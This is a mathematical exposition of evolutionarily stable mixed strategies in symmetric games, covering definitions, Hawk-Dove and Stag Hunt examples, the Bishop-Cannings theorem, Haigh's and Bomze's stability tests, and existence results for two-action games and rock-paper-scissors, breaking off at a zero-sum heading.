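# Evolutionarily stable mixed strategies: definition, existence, computation and their place among refinements of Nash equilibrium

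## What an evolutionarily stable strategy is

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy that earns strictly more than any rare alternative once nearly everyone in a population plays it. The idea came out of biology but belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's payoff depends on what the others do. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) proposed it in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. An ESS can be a single fixed action, but in many games the only ESS is a mixture of several actions, each played with a fixed probability.

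### Games, mixtures and equilibria

The setting is a symmetric two-player game. Both players choose from the same finite list of actions (also called pure strategies), and both have the same payoff matrix A, whose entry a_ij is what a player gets for action i when the opponent plays action j. The Stag Hunt is a simple example, and the payoffs used here come from a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2010), *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Two hunters each go after either a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which one can catch alone.

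| Payoff to the row player | Opponent hunts stag | Opponent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

A mixed strategy x is a probability distribution over the actions, with x_i the probability of action i. Its expected payoff against a strategy y is

u(x, y) = Σ x_i a_ij y_j, summed over all pairs of actions i and j.

This formula is linear in each strategy separately. The payoff to a mixture is therefore the average of the payoffs to its actions, and the payoff against a mixed opponent is the average of the payoffs against that opponent's actions, both weighted by the actions' probabilities. Most of the arguments below rely on these two facts.

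The support of x is the set of actions that x plays with positive probability. A best response to x is a strategy that earns the highest payoff against x, and the extended support of x is the set of actions that are best responses to x, including any that x never plays. A symmetric Nash equilibrium is a strategy that is a best response to itself, so if both players use it, neither gains by switching. A mixture earns the average of its actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be a best response only if every action in its support is one too. The Stag Hunt has three symmetric equilibria: always stag, always hare, and the mixture that hunts stag with probability 3/4, against which both actions earn 3.

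Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has such an equilibrium. He defined a continuous rule that takes the players' current strategies and moves probability towards any action that would do better than the player's present mixture. A set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the rule leaves it unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such set exists. Because the rule treats interchangeable players alike, it turns symmetric play into symmetric play, so the same theorem guarantees a symmetric equilibrium in every finite symmetric game.

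A Nash equilibrium does not rule out deviations that do equally well. Every mixed equilibrium has such deviations, because each action in its support earns the same payoff against the mixture as the mixture does. The equilibrium condition therefore does not prevent a population from drifting towards one of those actions.

### The puzzle of limited fighting

In some species, males have less deadly weapons or use more restrained tactics than natural selection might be expected to produce, given that the winner of a fight gains mates, territory or rank. In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold off when a rival turns and exposes its side, and the horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backward that two males have to kneel to fight. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard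 Smith and Price objected that this relies on group selection, which is effective only in rather special circumstances, and looked for an advantage to the individual animal.

The advantage of a fighting style depends on what rivals do, so Maynard Smith and Price looked for a strategy that would persist once common. They ran a computer simulation of five candidates, with 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. A win scored 60 points and a serious injury −100, with smaller adjustments for scratches and time saved. "Hawk", which always uses dangerous tactics, averaged −19.5 against another Hawk. "Mouse", which runs as soon as the opponent turns dangerous, averaged +19.5 against Hawk, so Mice can invade a population of Hawks. Maynard Smith and Price judged "Retaliator", which fights by convention but answers dangerous tactics in kind, to be stable.

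Retaliator narrowly fails the exact definition they gave later in the same paper. Mice and Retaliators never escalate against one another, so every pairing among them gives a payoff of 29.0 and selection does not remove Mice. They noted this tie and that, as a result, once Mice exceed about 7% of the population, a fifth type that occasionally tests its opponent with a dangerous move displaces Retaliator.

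The idea had a forerunner in W. D. Hamilton's 1967 work on sex ratios, which called a ratio "unbeatable" if no parent could beat it by choosing another. In a 1972 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith wrote that "the credit should go to Dr Price and not to me". His *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) also defended applying game theory to animals. The payoffs measure contribution to reproductive success, which gives a single numerical scale for animals, whereas it is hard to put money, injury and death on one scale for human players.

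### The definition in two forms

Take a large population in which a share 1 − ε plays the resident strategy x and a small share ε plays some mutant strategy y. Someone who meets a random member of this population faces, on average, the mixture w = (1 − ε)x + εy. The population form of the definition is then as follows: x is an ESS if for every strategy y other than x there is a threshold ε_y > 0 such that

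u(x, w) > u(y, w) whenever 0 < ε < ε_y.

This is the form with which Ganzfried (2025) introduces the concept in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games*. According to Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, it goes back to Taylor and Jonker in 1978. The 1973 paper has a different form, a test with two conditions. The names for them here follow City, University of London's *MA3662 Lecture 16*:

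- Equilibrium condition: u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) for every strategy y.
- Stability condition: if y differs from x and u(y, x) = u(x, x), then u(x, y) > u(y, y).

To see that the two forms agree, fix a mutant y and write down the resident's lead over it in each kind of encounter. Against residents the lead is r = u(x, x) − u(y, x). Against mutants it is m = u(x, y) − u(y, y). Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the resident's overall lead in the mixed population is

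u(x, w) − u(y, w) = (1 − ε)r + εm.

As ε runs from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from r to m, and only its values for small positive ε matter. If r is positive, the line is positive for small ε, whatever the value of m. If r is negative, the line is negative for small ε, so the mutant does better. If r is zero, the lead is εm, which is positive exactly when m is. So the resident resists y exactly when r > 0, or when r = 0 and m > 0. Requiring this for every y gives the two conditions.

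A rare mutant meets almost only residents, so its performance against them usually determines whether it spreads. If it does exactly as well against residents as they do against each other, Maynard Smith and Price reasoned, it can still spread by genetic drift (chance fluctuation) until mutants meet one another regularly, and performance against mutants then matters.

The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, is not an ESS. Suppose a few mutants who always hunt stag enter a population playing this mixture. Residents and mutants both earn 3 against residents, but against mutants, residents earn 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75 and mutants earn 4. A pure equilibrium can fail in the same way. Easley and Kleinberg change the game so that someone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets 4 instead of 3. Always hunting stag is still an equilibrium,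 but hare-hunters now earn the same as stag-hunters against stag-hunters, and they earn 3 against hare-hunters while stag-hunters earn 0.

Every ESS is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, because the definition includes the equilibrium condition. Every strict equilibrium, meaning a strategy that is the only best response to itself, is an ESS, because no mutant does as well against it. Strict equilibria are always pure, so a mixed ESS depends on the stability condition. Nash's guarantee of existence does not extend to ESSs, and some games, including rock-paper-scissors, may have none. Mutants may also be mixed, and Easley and Kleinberg point out that in some games a mixed mutant can invade a pure strategy that no pure mutant can.

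### The invasion barrier

The line (1 − ε)r + εm also determines how large an invasion the resident can withstand. If m is zero or positive, the resident stays ahead at every mutant share below 1. If m is negative, the resident's lead falls to zero at ε = r/(r − m), the invasion barrier against y. For a population of stag-hunters facing hare-hunters, r = 4 − 3 = 1 and m = 0 − 3 = −3, so the barrier is 1/4. For a population of hare-hunters facing stag-hunters, r = 3 and m = −1, so the barrier is 3/4. Both pure strategies are stable, but hunting hare withstands a much larger invasion.

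The definition lets the barrier differ from mutant to mutant, and there are infinitely many mutants. In a finite two-player game, however, the barriers cannot shrink towards zero along any sequence of mutants, so a single positive barrier works against all of them. Josef Hofbauer and colleagues proved this in 1979, and the proof takes two steps.

Mutants that closely resemble the resident x need no separate check. The straight line from x through a mutant y, extended until some action in the support of x reaches probability zero, ends at a strategy z. Then y = (1 − t)x + tz for some t between 0 and 1, so y plays z with probability t and otherwise behaves like the resident. A share ε of y-mutants alters the population exactly as a share tε of z-mutants would, and the resident's payoff advantage over y is t times its advantage over z. Any barrier against z therefore also holds against y.

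That leaves only the strategies z that drop at least one action from the support of x. They form a closed and bounded set that does not contain x. On this set the barrier varies continuously with z, and it is never zero because x is an ESS. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum, so the smallest barrier is positive. The first step is necessary because the set of all mutants is not closed, as mutants can come arbitrarily close to x, where r and m both vanish. In the Stag Hunt, every mixed mutant among stag-hunters hunts hare with some probability and stag otherwise, so 1/4 is a barrier against all of them.

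The common barrier leads to a third way of stating the definition. If y is close to x, it can be written as (1 − ε)x + εz with ε below the common barrier, and then u(x, y) − u(y, y) = ε[u(x, y) − u(z, y)], which is positive. So an ESS earns more against every nearby strategy than that strategy earns against itself, a property known as local superiority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) lists the three properties (ESS, common barrier, local superiority) as equivalent. The equivalence can fail with more than two players, because an ESS may then lack a common barrier.

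### Hawk and Dove

The standard example of a mixed ESS is the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent gives way, and a Dove retreats as soon as the opponent attacks. When two Hawks fight, each wins half the time, and the loser's payoff is −C. Two Doves share the prize. Many authors credit this two-action game to the 1973 paper, but its simulation has five strategies and no two-by-two matrix.

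| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If V is at least C, Hawk is an ESS, because it earns at least as much as Dove against a Hawk and more than Dove against a Dove. If V < C, Hawks in a population of Hawks earn a negative payoff per contest, so a Dove does better by earning 0. In a population of Doves, a Hawk earns V while the Doves earn V/2. Neither action is then a best response to itself, so neither can be an ESS.

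Any stable strategy must be a mixture of the two. Let it play Hawk with probability h. Both actions have to earn the same against it, so

h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2.

Collecting terms gives V = hC, so h = V/C. Aggression becomes rarer as injury becomes more harmful relative to the value of the prize. This mixed strategy gives the only symmetric equilibrium. The game also has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one player is the Hawk and the other the Dove, but these require a way to tell the players apart, which is missing in a single population where anyone may meet anyone.

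Checking whether the mixture is stable takes one more calculation. Conitzer (2018) does it in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* with payoffs of 1 for Dove against Dove, 0 for Dove against Hawk, 2 for Hawk against Dove and −1 for Hawk against Hawk. These correspond to V = 2 and C = 4, so the candidate x plays each action half the time.

Against x, Dove earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ and Hawk earns ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½. Every mixture of the two also earns ½, so the equilibrium condition holds with equality for every mutant, and whether x is evolutionarily stable depends on the stability condition.

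Now let a mutant y play Dove with probability p. Against y, a Dove earns p and a Hawk earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. The resident plays each half the time and earns

u(x, y) = ½p + ½(3p − 1) = 2p − ½.

The mutant, against its own kind, earns

u(y, y) = p × p + (1 − p)(3p − 1) = −2p² + 4p − 1.

The resident's advantage is the difference:

u(x, y) − u(y, y) = 2p² − 2p + ½ = 2(p − ½)².

The square is positive unless p = ½, in which case the mutant is the same as x. So x is an ESS. For general V and C, the same steps give (C/2)(q − V/C)², where q is the mutant's probability of playing Hawk. The resident does better against mutants than they do against each other because it plays the better reply more often than they do. The better reply is Dove if the mutants are too aggressive and Hawk if they are too timid.

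Since r = 0 and m > 0 for every mutant here, the invasion barrier is 1, the highest possible. Even if nine tenths of the population played some other strategy y, the remaining tenth playing x would earn more than they did. Stability doesn't make the mixture good for the population. Everyone earns ½ at the stable mixture, whereas Doves in an all-Dove population would earn 1 each. The low average payoff can persist because any mutants would earn less than those playing x.

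### Two readings of a mixture

A stable mixture of half Hawk and half Dove can describe either a population in which every individual randomises equally between the two in each contest, or one in which half the animals always play Hawk and half always play Dove. Maynard Smith and Price already allowed for both. Their paper ends with a contest in which neither side can injure the other and the one that persists longer wins. No fixed persistence time is stable there, and they concluded that a stable population must either be genetically polymorphic, with different individuals programmed for different times, or consist of individuals that vary their behaviour from contest to contest.

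A strategy earns the same expected payoff in both populations, because that payoff depends only on how often a random opponent plays each action. In the second population, Hawks and Doves also earn the same as each other, which is necessary for neither type to crowd out the other. Suppose Hawks rise to 60%. A Dove then earns 0.4 and a Hawk earns 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so selection reduces the share of Hawks. An individual that randomised half and half would earn 0.3, compared with the population average of 0.28. The difference of 0.02 equals 2(p − ½)² at p = 0.4.

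The ESS definition is limited because its conditions compare the resident with one mutant type at a time. In the example above, the randomiser beats the average but not the Dove. If Hawks and Doves both appear among randomisers, the resident cannot outdo both, because its payoff is always the midpoint of theirs. Likewise, no mixture can outdo every action in its support, since at least one of them must do as well as their average. A theorem in *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) states that any strategy stable against several simultaneous kinds of mutant must be pure. A mixed ESS is therefore stable in a weaker sense than a pure strict equilibrium. It fixes the proportions in which the population plays the actions but not which individuals play them, which matters for how the population changes over time.

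## How to test whether a mixed strategy is stable

Testing a mixture x starts with the equilibrium condition, which requires that every action in the support earn the same payoff against x and that no other action earn more. Checking this takes only arithmetic. The same payoffs determine which mutants earn as much against x as x itself does, namely those whose support lies inside the extended support of x. The stability condition must hold against each of these mutants.

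A mixture has infinitely many such mutants, so a practical test needs a finite calculation that covers them all. The game's other equilibria may already rule the mixture out, so they are worth checking first.

### The Bishop-Cannings theorem

Suppose that x is an ESS and that y is a different strategy that plays only best responses to x. Then y earns the same payoff against x as x does, so the stability condition gives u(x, y) > u(y, y), and y is not a best response to itself. Therefore x is the only symmetric equilibrium strategy whose support lies inside the extended support of x. This is the Bishop-Cannings theorem, often stated in the weaker form that no such y can be an ESS.

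Bishop, Broom and Southwell, three former students of the mathematician Chris Cannings, describe the theorem's origin in a review of his work. Maynard Smith had proposed a solution to the waiting contest, in which the side that persists longer wins, but his argument was incomplete. Cannings completed it with Tim Bishop, then his doctoral student. They noticed that some of the reasoning applied to ESSs in general, and they published three theorems. One states that all actions in the support of an ESS have the same payoff against it. Some teachers, including Geritz (2011) in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, use the name "Bishop-Cannings theorem" for that statement instead.

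The best-known consequence is that the support of one ESS cannot equal the support of another or lie inside it, because the support of a strategy that is a best response to itself always lies inside that strategy's extended support. An ESS that plays every action is also the only symmetric equilibrium of its game. These results depend on there being two players. Bishop and colleagues report that with three or more, one ESS's support can lie inside another's.

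The theorem also gives two quick ways to reject a candidate. An action that is a best response to itself never appears in a mixed ESS, so we can rule out the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt without calculating payoffs against mutants. If two different equilibria have the same support, neither is stable, because each is a tying mutant against the other.

### One expression for every mutant

A candidate that survives this screening needs the full test, which rests on a short identity. In matrix notation u(x, y) = x'Ay, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. Write z = y − x for the mutant's departure from the resident, so that z lists how much more or less often the mutant plays each action. The entries of z sum to zero, because both strategies' probabilities sum to one. The mutant's lead over the resident, when both meet a mutant, is

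u(y, y) − u(x, y) = z'Ay = z'Ax + z'Az.

The term z'Ax equals u(y, x) − u(x, x), which is zero if y is a best response to x. Hence, for every mutant that ties,

u(y, y) − u(x, y) = (y − x)'A(y − x).

An equilibrium x is an ESS exactly when this quantity is negative for every best response y other than x. Doubling the difference between y and x multiplies the quantity by four without changing its sign, so the result of the test depends on the direction in which a mutant differs from x, not on the size of the difference.

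With two actions there is just one direction, up to sign: play action 1 more often and action 2 less often by the same amount t. Then z = (t, −t) and

z'Az = t²(a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁).

A mixed equilibrium of two actions is an ESS exactly when a₁₁ + a₂₂ < a₁₂ + a₂₁, that is, when the actions earn more in total against each other than against themselves. In the Hawk-Dove game, a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ is (V − C)/2 + V/2 − V − 0 = −C/2, which is negative and matches the coefficient from the longer calculation. In the Stag Hunt it is 4 + 3 − 0 − 3 = 4, so the mixed equilibrium is not an ESS.

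Geritz gives an example about parental care. Raising a brood costs C and is worth V to the pair, so V/2 to each parent. If both parents stay, they split the cost. If one runs, the other pays all of it, and if both run, the brood dies. With V > 2C, a parent does better to run if the other stays and to stay if the other runs. Both actions earn the same when a parent stays with probability (V − 2C)/(V − C). For staying and running, the expression in brackets is

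(V − C)/2 + 0 − (V/2 − C) − V/2 = −(V − C)/2,

which is negative, so this mixture is an ESS.

### Haigh's matrix

With more than two actions there are infinitely many directions, and the entries of z must sum to zero. *Game theory and evolution* (Haigh, 1975) removes this constraint by eliminating one entry. Suppose the best responses to x are numbered from 1 to m, where m is an action that x plays. Any reweighting of these actions moves some probability between action m and each of the others. Let w_i be the amount that each other action i gains, with a negative w_i meaning a loss. Action m then changes by minus the sum of the w_i.

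Moving one unit of probability from action m to action i changes a strategy by e_i − e_m, where e_i is the strategy that always plays i. So z is the sum of the terms w_i(e_i − e_m), and multiplying out z'Az gives

z'Az = Σ w_i w_j (e_i − e_m)'A(e_j − e_m) = Σ w_i w_j d_ij = w'Dw,

summed over all i and j from 1 to m − 1, with

d_ij = a_ij + a_mm − a_im − a_mj.

The matrix D has one fewer row and one fewer column than the table of payoffs among the best responses, and the entries of w can now vary independently. Any mutant that differs from x has a non-zero w, because the last probability cannot change unless at least one of the first m − 1 does.

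If D is negative definite (w'Dw < 0 for every non-zero w), then every tying mutant does worse against itself than x does against it, so x is an ESS. This direction of Haigh's result holds without exception. The choice of m does not matter, because each choice expresses the same quantity z'Az in different coordinates. If x has only one best response, it is a strict equilibrium and needs no test.

### Abakuks's correction

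Haigh claimed that, conversely, every ESS has a negative definite D. Abakuks found the mistake in 1980. According to Etessami and Lochbihler in *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, the converse holds if at most one best response lies outside the support of x, but it can fail if two or more do.

Negative definiteness is a condition on every w, but a mutant can depart from x only in certain directions. An action that x never plays has probability zero, so a mutant can play it more often but not less. If x plays all its best responses, this restriction never applies, because a small enough step in any direction leaves all their probabilities positive. If x leaves one best response unused, a mutant cannot move in directions that would lower that action's probability. But the mutant can move in the opposite of each of those directions, and z'Az is the same for z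 and −z, so a condition on the directions a mutant can take also covers those it cannot.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors from Etessami and Lochbihler has one unused best response.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | −1 | b |

Against action 1, actions 1 and 3 both earn 1 and action 2 earns −1. Taking action 1 as action m leaves only action 3, so D is the single number b + 1 − 1 − (−1) = b + 1. Action 1 is therefore an ESS if and only if b < −1. Passing Haigh's test is both necessary and sufficient for stability here.

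When there are two unused best responses, a direction can raise the probability of one and lower that of the other. No mutant can move in such a direction or its opposite, because each would lower a probability that is already zero. Negative definiteness still imposes a condition on these directions, and in the following game a stable strategy fails that condition.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
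|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Action 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

All three actions earn 1 against action 1, so action 1 is an equilibrium and every mutant ties with it. Taking action 1 as m again, the entries of D for actions 2 and 3 are

- d₂₂ = −1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = −1, and d₃₃ is the same
- d₂₃ = −2 + 1 − 1 − 0 = −2, and d₃₂ is the same.

If a mutant plays action 2 with probability p and action 3 with probability q, its lead over action 1 is

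w'Dw = −p² − 4pq − q².

The probabilities p and q cannot be negative, so the lead is below zero unless both are zero, and action 1 is an ESS. Yet D is not negative definite, because p = 1 and q = −1 give −1 + 4 − 1 = 2. No mutant has that w, because it would have to play action 3 with a negative probability.

### The exact condition

Bomze published the exact criterion in 1992. It uses Haigh's matrix D but tests only the directions in which a mutant can deviate from the equilibrium. If action m is in the support of an equilibrium x, then x is an ESS if and only if w'Dw < 0 for every non-zero w whose entries are non-negative for the actions that x does not play. Entries for actions in the support may have either sign.

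Etessami and Lochbihler prove essentially the same condition by elementary steps. Every mutant that ties with x has a permitted w, because it cannot play an unused action with negative probability. So if the condition holds, x does better against each of these mutants than the mutant does against itself. For the converse, suppose we move a short distance from x in the direction of any permitted w. Only the probabilities of actions that x plays can fall, and they stay positive if the step is short enough. The result is a mixed strategy made up of best responses, so if x is an ESS, w'Dw must be negative. The choice of m matters for this test, though not for negative definiteness. If m were an unused action, its probability could only rise, and the sign restrictions would no longer fall on separate entries of w.

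This kind of property is called copositivity. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if v'Qv ≥ 0 for every v without negative entries, and strictly copositive if v'Qv > 0 for every such v except zero. Positive definite matrices satisfy the strict inequality for all non-zero v, so they are strictly copositive, but some strictly copositive matrices are not positive definite. If x is a single action and several others tie with it, Bomze's condition is exactly that −D is strictly copositive. If x mixes two or more actions, the sign restriction applies to only some entries of w.

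A two-by-two symmetric matrix with diagonal entries q₁₁ and q₂₂ and off-diagonal entry q₁₂ is strictly copositive when both diagonal entries are positive and q₁₂ > −√(q₁₁q₂₂). To be positive definite, it must also satisfy q₁₂ < √(q₁₁q₂₂). In the game above, −D has 1 on the diagonal and 2 off it, so it is strictly copositive (2 > −1) but not positive definite (2 > 1).

Changing the two payoffs of −2 in that game to +2 makes the resident strategy unstable. The diagonal entries of −D stay at 1, but the off-diagonal entry becomes −2, which is below the lower bound. The determinant is −3 in both games, so the determinant alone does not determine stability. In the changed game, mutants that always play action 2 earn −1 against each other while residents earn 0 against them, so these mutants cannot invade. The same is true of action 3. But mutants that play actions 2 and 3 half the time each earn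 (−1 + 2 + 2 − 1)/4 = ½ against each other while residents still earn 0 against them, so these mutants can invade.

A mixed strategy with unused best responses calls for both kinds of check. Consider this game with four actions.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
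| Action 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Action 4 | 1 | −1 | −5 | −4 |

Against the mixture that plays actions 1 and 2 half the time each, every action earns 0. Take action 2 as m, and let a mutant change the probability of action 1 by f and play actions 3 and 4 with probabilities p and q. The formula for D gives

w'Dw = −2f² + 4f(p + q) − 3p² − 8pq − 3q².

Here f can have either sign, but p and q cannot be negative. For given p and q, the mutant does best with f = p + q. Substituting this leaves −p² − 4pq − q², the expression from the three-action game, which is negative unless p and q are both zero. In that case the whole expression is −2f², which is negative unless f is also zero. The mixture is therefore an ESS, although D is again not negative definite. The same two steps work for any mixture with unused best responses. The part of D that belongs to the support must be negative definite, and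 the expression left after the mutant has chosen its best support probabilities must be negative for all permitted amounts of the unused actions.

The exact condition takes a lot of computation to check when the strategy leaves many best responses unused. *A New Certificate For Copositivity* notes that checking copositivity is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large matrix. Bomze nevertheless built his criterion into an algorithm that lists all the ESSs of a game.

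### Regular ESSs and the determinant check

An ESS is regular if its support equals its extended support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every pure best response to itself. Every strict equilibrium is regular, and so is the Hawk-Dove mixture. The stable strategies in the three-action Abakuks example and the four-action game are not regular.

For a regular ESS, no entry of w has a sign restriction, so Bomze's condition simplifies to D being negative definite. This is the same as −D being positive definite. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when the determinants of its top-left blocks, of size one, size two and so on up to the whole matrix, are all positive. Checking −D this way takes at most one fewer determinant than the number of actions the strategy uses. Etessami and Lochbihler point out that a computer can do this in polynomial time.

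The simplest case is an equilibrium mixture that plays every action of its game. Every mutant then earns the same payoff against the mixture as the mixture earns against itself, as *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) notes, so only the stability condition is left to check. The following game is an example.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
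|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Equal payoffs require 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 2x₁ + x₃ = 2x₁ + x₂. The last equality gives x₂ = x₃, the first then gives x₁ = (3/2)x₂, and since the probabilities sum to one, x = (3/7, 2/7, 2/7). Each action earns 8/7 against it. With action 3 as m,

- d₁₁ = 0 + 0 − 2 − 2 = −4
- d₁₂ = d₂₁ = 2 + 0 − 2 − 1 = −1
- d₂₂ = 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

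The top-left entry of −D is 4 and its determinant is 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7. Both are positive, so D is negative definite and x is an ESS. By the Bishop-Cannings theorem it is the only symmetric equilibrium of the game. Writing −w'Dw as a sum of squares also gives the resident's lead over any mutant y:

u(x, y) − u(y, y) = 3(y₁ − 3/7)² + (y₂ − 2/7)² + (y₃ − 2/7)².

A mutant that always plays action 1, for instance, earns 0 against its own kind, while the resident earns 8/7 against it.

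This test is easy to misapply when the payoff matrix is not symmetric, because D need not be symmetric either, and the determinant rule applies only to symmetric matrices. Replacing d_ij and d_ji with their average fixes this and leaves w'Dw unchanged. Suppose D has −1 in both diagonal positions, 4 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left. Without averaging, −D has a top-left entry of 1 and a determinant of 1, so the strategy seems to pass. After averaging, the off-diagonal entries of D are 2, the determinant of −D is 1 − 4 = −3, and the strategy fails.

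The other mistake is to check actions only two at a time. In any ESS, each pair of actions in the support must satisfy the two-action inequality, a_ii + a_jj < a_ij + a_ji, because mutants can shift probability between just those two. But the inequality is not sufficient even when it holds for every pair, as this game shows, so Geritz is wrong to state that checking consecutive pairs is enough when a mixture plays every action.

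| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Action 2 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Action 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Every action earns 13/3 against the mixture that plays each a third of the time, and all three pairs pass: 0 + 0 < 9 + 9 for actions 1 and 2, and 0 + 5 < 4 + 4 for each of the other two pairs. But the mixture is not stable, because −D has 3 on the diagonal and −6 off it, so its determinant is 9 − 36 = −27. A mutant that always plays action 3 earns 5 against another such mutant, while the resident earns only 13/3 against it. The pair tests miss this mutant because it shifts probability from both actions 1 and 2 to action 3, and each test checks only shifts between two actions.

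Unused best responses depend on exact ties between payoffs. In the Abakuks example, if actions 2 and 3 earn 0.99 instead of 1 against action 1, action 1 becomes a strict equilibrium and the difficulty disappears. Etessami and Lochbihler cite a result of the economist John Harsanyi that almost all games have only regular equilibria, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible payoffs. So if the payoffs are measurements, the determinant check will nearly always be enough.

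Rounding on a computer can hide whether two payoffs are equal. *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2026), which studies a leader facing an evolving population, therefore adds safety margins to the test. Any action that earns within, say, 0.00001 of the best payoff counts as a best response. The largest value of z'Az over all departures of length one open to a mutant must then be at most −0.00001, instead of merely negative. Counting extra actions as best responses only adds directions to the test, so a strategy that passes is an ESS, provided it is an exact equilibrium. Some ESSs fail because their advantage over certain mutants is smaller than the margin. Each would pass with small enough margins, but one cannot know in advance how small they need to be.

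## Which games have a stable strategy, and how many

The tests described so far apply to a candidate strategy. A game may have several strategies that pass them, or none. No known fast method determines whether any exist, and how many, for every large game. Short arguments answer these questions for some important families of games, and probability theory describes what to expect when payoffs are random.

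### Games with two actions

Every game with two actions has an ESS, with one trivial exception. Write the payoffs as follows.

| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | a | b |
| Action 2 | c | d |

If a > c, action 1 is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. If d > b, the same is true of action 2. Both inequalities hold in the Stag Hunt.

Suppose that neither holds, so that a ≤ c and d ≤ b. If a = c and b > d, action 1 ties with action 2 against action 1 but does better against action 2. A mutant y that plays action 2 with probability q then trails the resident by

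u(1, y) − u(y, y) = q²(b − d),

which is positive, so action 1 is an ESS. In the same way, action 2 is an ESS if b = d and c > a.

If a < c and d < b, each action is the better reply to the other, and neither is an equilibrium on its own. The two earn the same against a mixture that plays action 1 with probability p when pa + (1 − p)b = pc + (1 − p)d, which gives

p = (b − d) / [(b − d) + (c − a)].

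This mixture is an ESS because a + d < b + c, the inequality derived earlier for two actions. With the Hawk-Dove payoffs, the formula gives (V/2)/(C/2) = V/C, as before.

The exception is a = c and b = d. The two actions are then duplicates, so all strategies earn the same against any given opponent, and no resident can earn strictly more than a mutant.

### Rock-paper-scissors

A game with three actions can lack an ESS even when no two actions are duplicates. Suppose a win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a tie t.

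| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays scissors | Opponent plays paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | t | 1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | t | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −1 | t |

Take first the mixture x that plays each action a third of the time. Every strategy earns t/3 against x, and x earns t/3 against every strategy. When two players both use a strategy y, wins and losses cancel on average and only the ties count, so u(y, y) = t(y₁² + y₂² + y₃²). The resident's lead over a mutant is therefore

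u(x, y) − u(y, y) = −t[(y₁ − 1/3)² + (y₂ − 1/3)² + (y₃ − 1/3)²].

This is positive for every mutant if t < 0. Mutants who favour one action tie with each other more often than residents tie with them, so they do worse than residents against mutants when ties have a negative payoff. If t = 0, mutants and residents do equally well, and selection does not return the population to x. If t > 0, every mutant does better against its own kind than x does against it.

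A single action earns t against itself, and the action that beats it earns 1 against it. So all three pure strategies are strict equilibria if t > 1, and none is an equilibrium if t < 1. At t = 1 the two payoffs tie, but the action that beats the resident earns 1 against itself while the resident earns −1 against it, so the resident is not stable. By the two-action inequality, a mixture of two actions can be an ESS only if 2t < 0. But when t is negative, the equal mixture of all three actions is already an ESS, and the Bishop-Cannings theorem then rules out any other.

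The game has one mixed ESS for t < 0, no ESS for t from 0 to 1, and three pure ones for t > 1. Etessami and Lochbihler reach the same counts, but they report four equilibria for t > 1 when there are seven. At t = 2, for example, playing rock with probability 1/4 and scissors with probability 3/4 is an equilibrium, because both actions earn 5/4 against it and paper earns −1/2. Each pair of actions has an equilibrium of this kind, and none of them is stable.

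If t lies strictly between 0 and 1, every candidate for an ESS fails by a definite margin, so the game still has no ESS after small enough changes to all nine payoffs. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies of Random Games, and the Vertices of Random Polygons* (Hart, Rinott and Weiss, 2008) also points out that, for games of this kind, whole regions of the space of payoffs contain no game with an ESS.

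### Zero-sum games

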